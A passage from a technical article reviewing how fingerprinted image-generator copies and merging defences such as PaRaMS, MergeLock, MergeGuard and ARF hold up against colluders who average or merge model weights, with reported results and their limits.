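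They also used PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel and is higher when the images match more closely. With ten colluders it was 11.4 dB, compared with 30 to 31 dB for three other fingerprinting schemes. A PSNR of 30 dB means a typical error of about 3% of the full brightness range, and 11.4 dB means about 27%. Larger coalitions did no better, as PSNR fell from 12.6 dB with three colluders to 11.0 dB with twenty.

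This is about as much damage as destroying the module does. When Fei and colleagues filled the module of a single copy with random numbers, the PSNR was 12.2 dB and the FID 95.9. Mixing in only 10% of a second copy also badly degraded the images.

Three non-linear ways of combining two copies also failed, with PSNRs between 5 and 6 dB. The failure of one of them, the power mean, is weak evidence for the defence. This method squares the weights, averages them and takes the square root, which makes every weight positive and would probably ruin undefended copies too. Fei and colleagues report no results for undefended copies in this test.

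The transformations did not help preserve the marks. With or without them, the code read from the average of two copies matched each colluder's code in only about 75% of places. The scheme therefore prevents use of the combined model but does not identify anyone who made it.

### What the defence doesn't cover

The transformations leave every copy's outputs unchanged, so they can't stop colluders who combine their copies' outputs instead of the weights. Fei and colleagues did not test this attack, or whether colluders could repair an averaged model by training it further.

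A coalition that undid the private transformations could again average ordinary copies. In their security analysis, Fei and colleagues assume that colluders know how the scheme works but not the random seeds used to generate each recipient's transformations. For 128 channels, they count 128! × 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of reorderings and sign flips, or more than 10²⁹².

That rules out guessing, but another method might still work. A shuffled deck of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, yet anyone can sort one in a few minutes. In the paper, the owner also derives the seeds from recipients' IDs, which the recipients may know, so mixing in a secret key would be safer.

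### How similar defences have held up

Several groups have used related methods against a different threat, in which someone merges a published model with others fine-tuned from the same public base model. Wei, Yu and Sakuma introduced PaRaMS, which reorders and rescales weights throughout a network, in *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025). When they merged a protected digit classifier with six other models, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 7.1%. Merged versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced little but noise.

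However, Wei and colleagues found that someone who knew the method could bring accuracy back to 80.3%. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero limited the recovery to 64.4%, but lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about one percentage point.

In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed MergeLock, which applies stronger transformations to a network's attention layers. An attempt to realign the protected weights recovered only about 5% of the original performance, and the researchers concluded that recovery was infeasible without data or a lot of computation.

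Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) overturned that conclusion in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, undoing MergeLock almost completely without knowing which defence they were facing. The table gives their results for eight merged image classifiers, as average accuracy on the protected model's task. Another defence, MergeBarrier, replaces part of the network with an approximation. MergeGuard, from *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* by Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), retrains and perturbs the weights. ARF, the remedy Guo and colleagues propose, moves some weights away from the public model during fine-tuning and then transforms them.

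| Defence | Outputs exactly preserved? | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after the attack and merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.2% | – |
| PaRaMS | Yes | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | Yes | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | No | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | No | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | No | 4.6% | 27.4% |

Combining PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier hardly helped, as accuracy still recovered to 60.7%. The two defences that preserve outputs exactly did worst. This makes sense, because an exact transformation can be reversed exactly, so anyone who finds the reverse can recover the original model.

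The defences that really change the model held up better, but they can make it less accurate. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the protected models' accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.3% with MergeGuard and to 88.1% with ARF. ARF's good result is provisional, since its designers tested it against an attack they had developed for other defences.

Guo and colleagues did not test the image-generator scheme, which is exact and reversible, like PaRaMS and MergeLock. The scheme might be harder to undo, because the attacker in their tests had the public model that the protected one started from, and the fingerprint module has no public original. But colluders can compare several versions of that module. The results don't settle whether the scheme is secure, but they are a good reason not to rely on the figure of 10²⁹².

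### Would every defence against merging stop colluders?

A defence can prevent merging with other models and still be useless against collusion. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, train a model's update Δ (the changes that fine-tuning makes to the base weights) to work only at full strength. If L(s) is the model's error when they multiply the update by s, they minimise

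L(1) − λ · (average of L(s)/s over other values of s),

where λ sets the strength of the protection. Merging usually dilutes each update, so a protected update stops working. When they merged eight updates by the simplest method, protecting one of them lowered average accuracy from 48.3% to 23.1%. That is worse than the 42.5% of the base model with no update at all. The protected updates worked as well as ordinary ones when used alone.

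The method also works when the owner releases an adapter instead of the full model. In the same tests, PaRaMS barely affected adapter merging, and MergeLock broke the adapters themselves.

But recipients of fingerprinted copies all have the same update, apart from their marks. If two of them average their copies, they get the update at full strength (½Δ + ½Δ = Δ), so the model should work. MergeGuard would have the same problem if the owner protected the model once and then marked the copies.

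Protection can make an average of recipients' copies useless only if it differs from copy to copy. An owner could draw new MergeLock transformations for each recipient, but Wang and colleagues tested only merges between a protected model and an unprotected one.

### What does this cost honest recipients?

Many people merge models for legitimate reasons. Wei and colleagues counted nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face in 2025. A defence that covers the whole network stops every recipient from merging the model. In tests of these defences, each failed merge counts as a success, whether or not the person merging had permission.

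The image-generator scheme probably restricts recipients less, because its transformations affect only one module in the image decoder. Fei and colleagues point out that people who customise these models mostly adjust the part before the decoder. A recipient could therefore merge that part with another model's and keep their own decoder. But if a company fine-tuned the decoders of two licensed copies and then averaged them, the merge would fail.

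Wang and colleagues suggest giving authorised users a secret key that restores the original weights. This is reasonable for a published model, but two recipients with keys could restore their copies and then collude. It would be safer for the owner to merge models for them. Wei and colleagues leave owner-controlled merging to future work. Jang and colleagues treat permitted merging as out of scope and recommend only that owners label protected models as intended for standalone use.

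### Does prevention count as collusion resilience?

The scheme by Fei and colleagues does not meet the requirement in *DeepMarks*, because a 75% match is too weak for the owner to trace the colluders reliably.

Making combined copies useless arguably still serves the same purpose as tracing them. A recipient who wants to leak a working model then has to leak their own copy, which carries their full code. This argument fails if colluders undo the transformations, because the owner then has to rely on codes that were not designed to trace coalitions.

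An owner who obtained the broken model's weights might still be able to trace the colluders. Fei and colleagues found that, after the transformations, the scales and shifts in different recipients' modules had an average similarity near zero. The owner can regenerate every recipient's module and compare it with the averaged one. If the whole modules are also nearly unrelated, the modules of ten equal contributors should each have a correlation of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with the average, and everyone else's should be close to zero. Fei and colleagues did not try this, and a coalition has little reason to release a broken model.

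Prevention, unlike tracing, also lets colluders check whether an attempt has worked. They can look at the images and keep trying until they succeed. An owner could use both defences, so that colluders who restored the images might still be traced through the code. Fei and colleagues plan to test their scheme with codes designed for fingerprinting.
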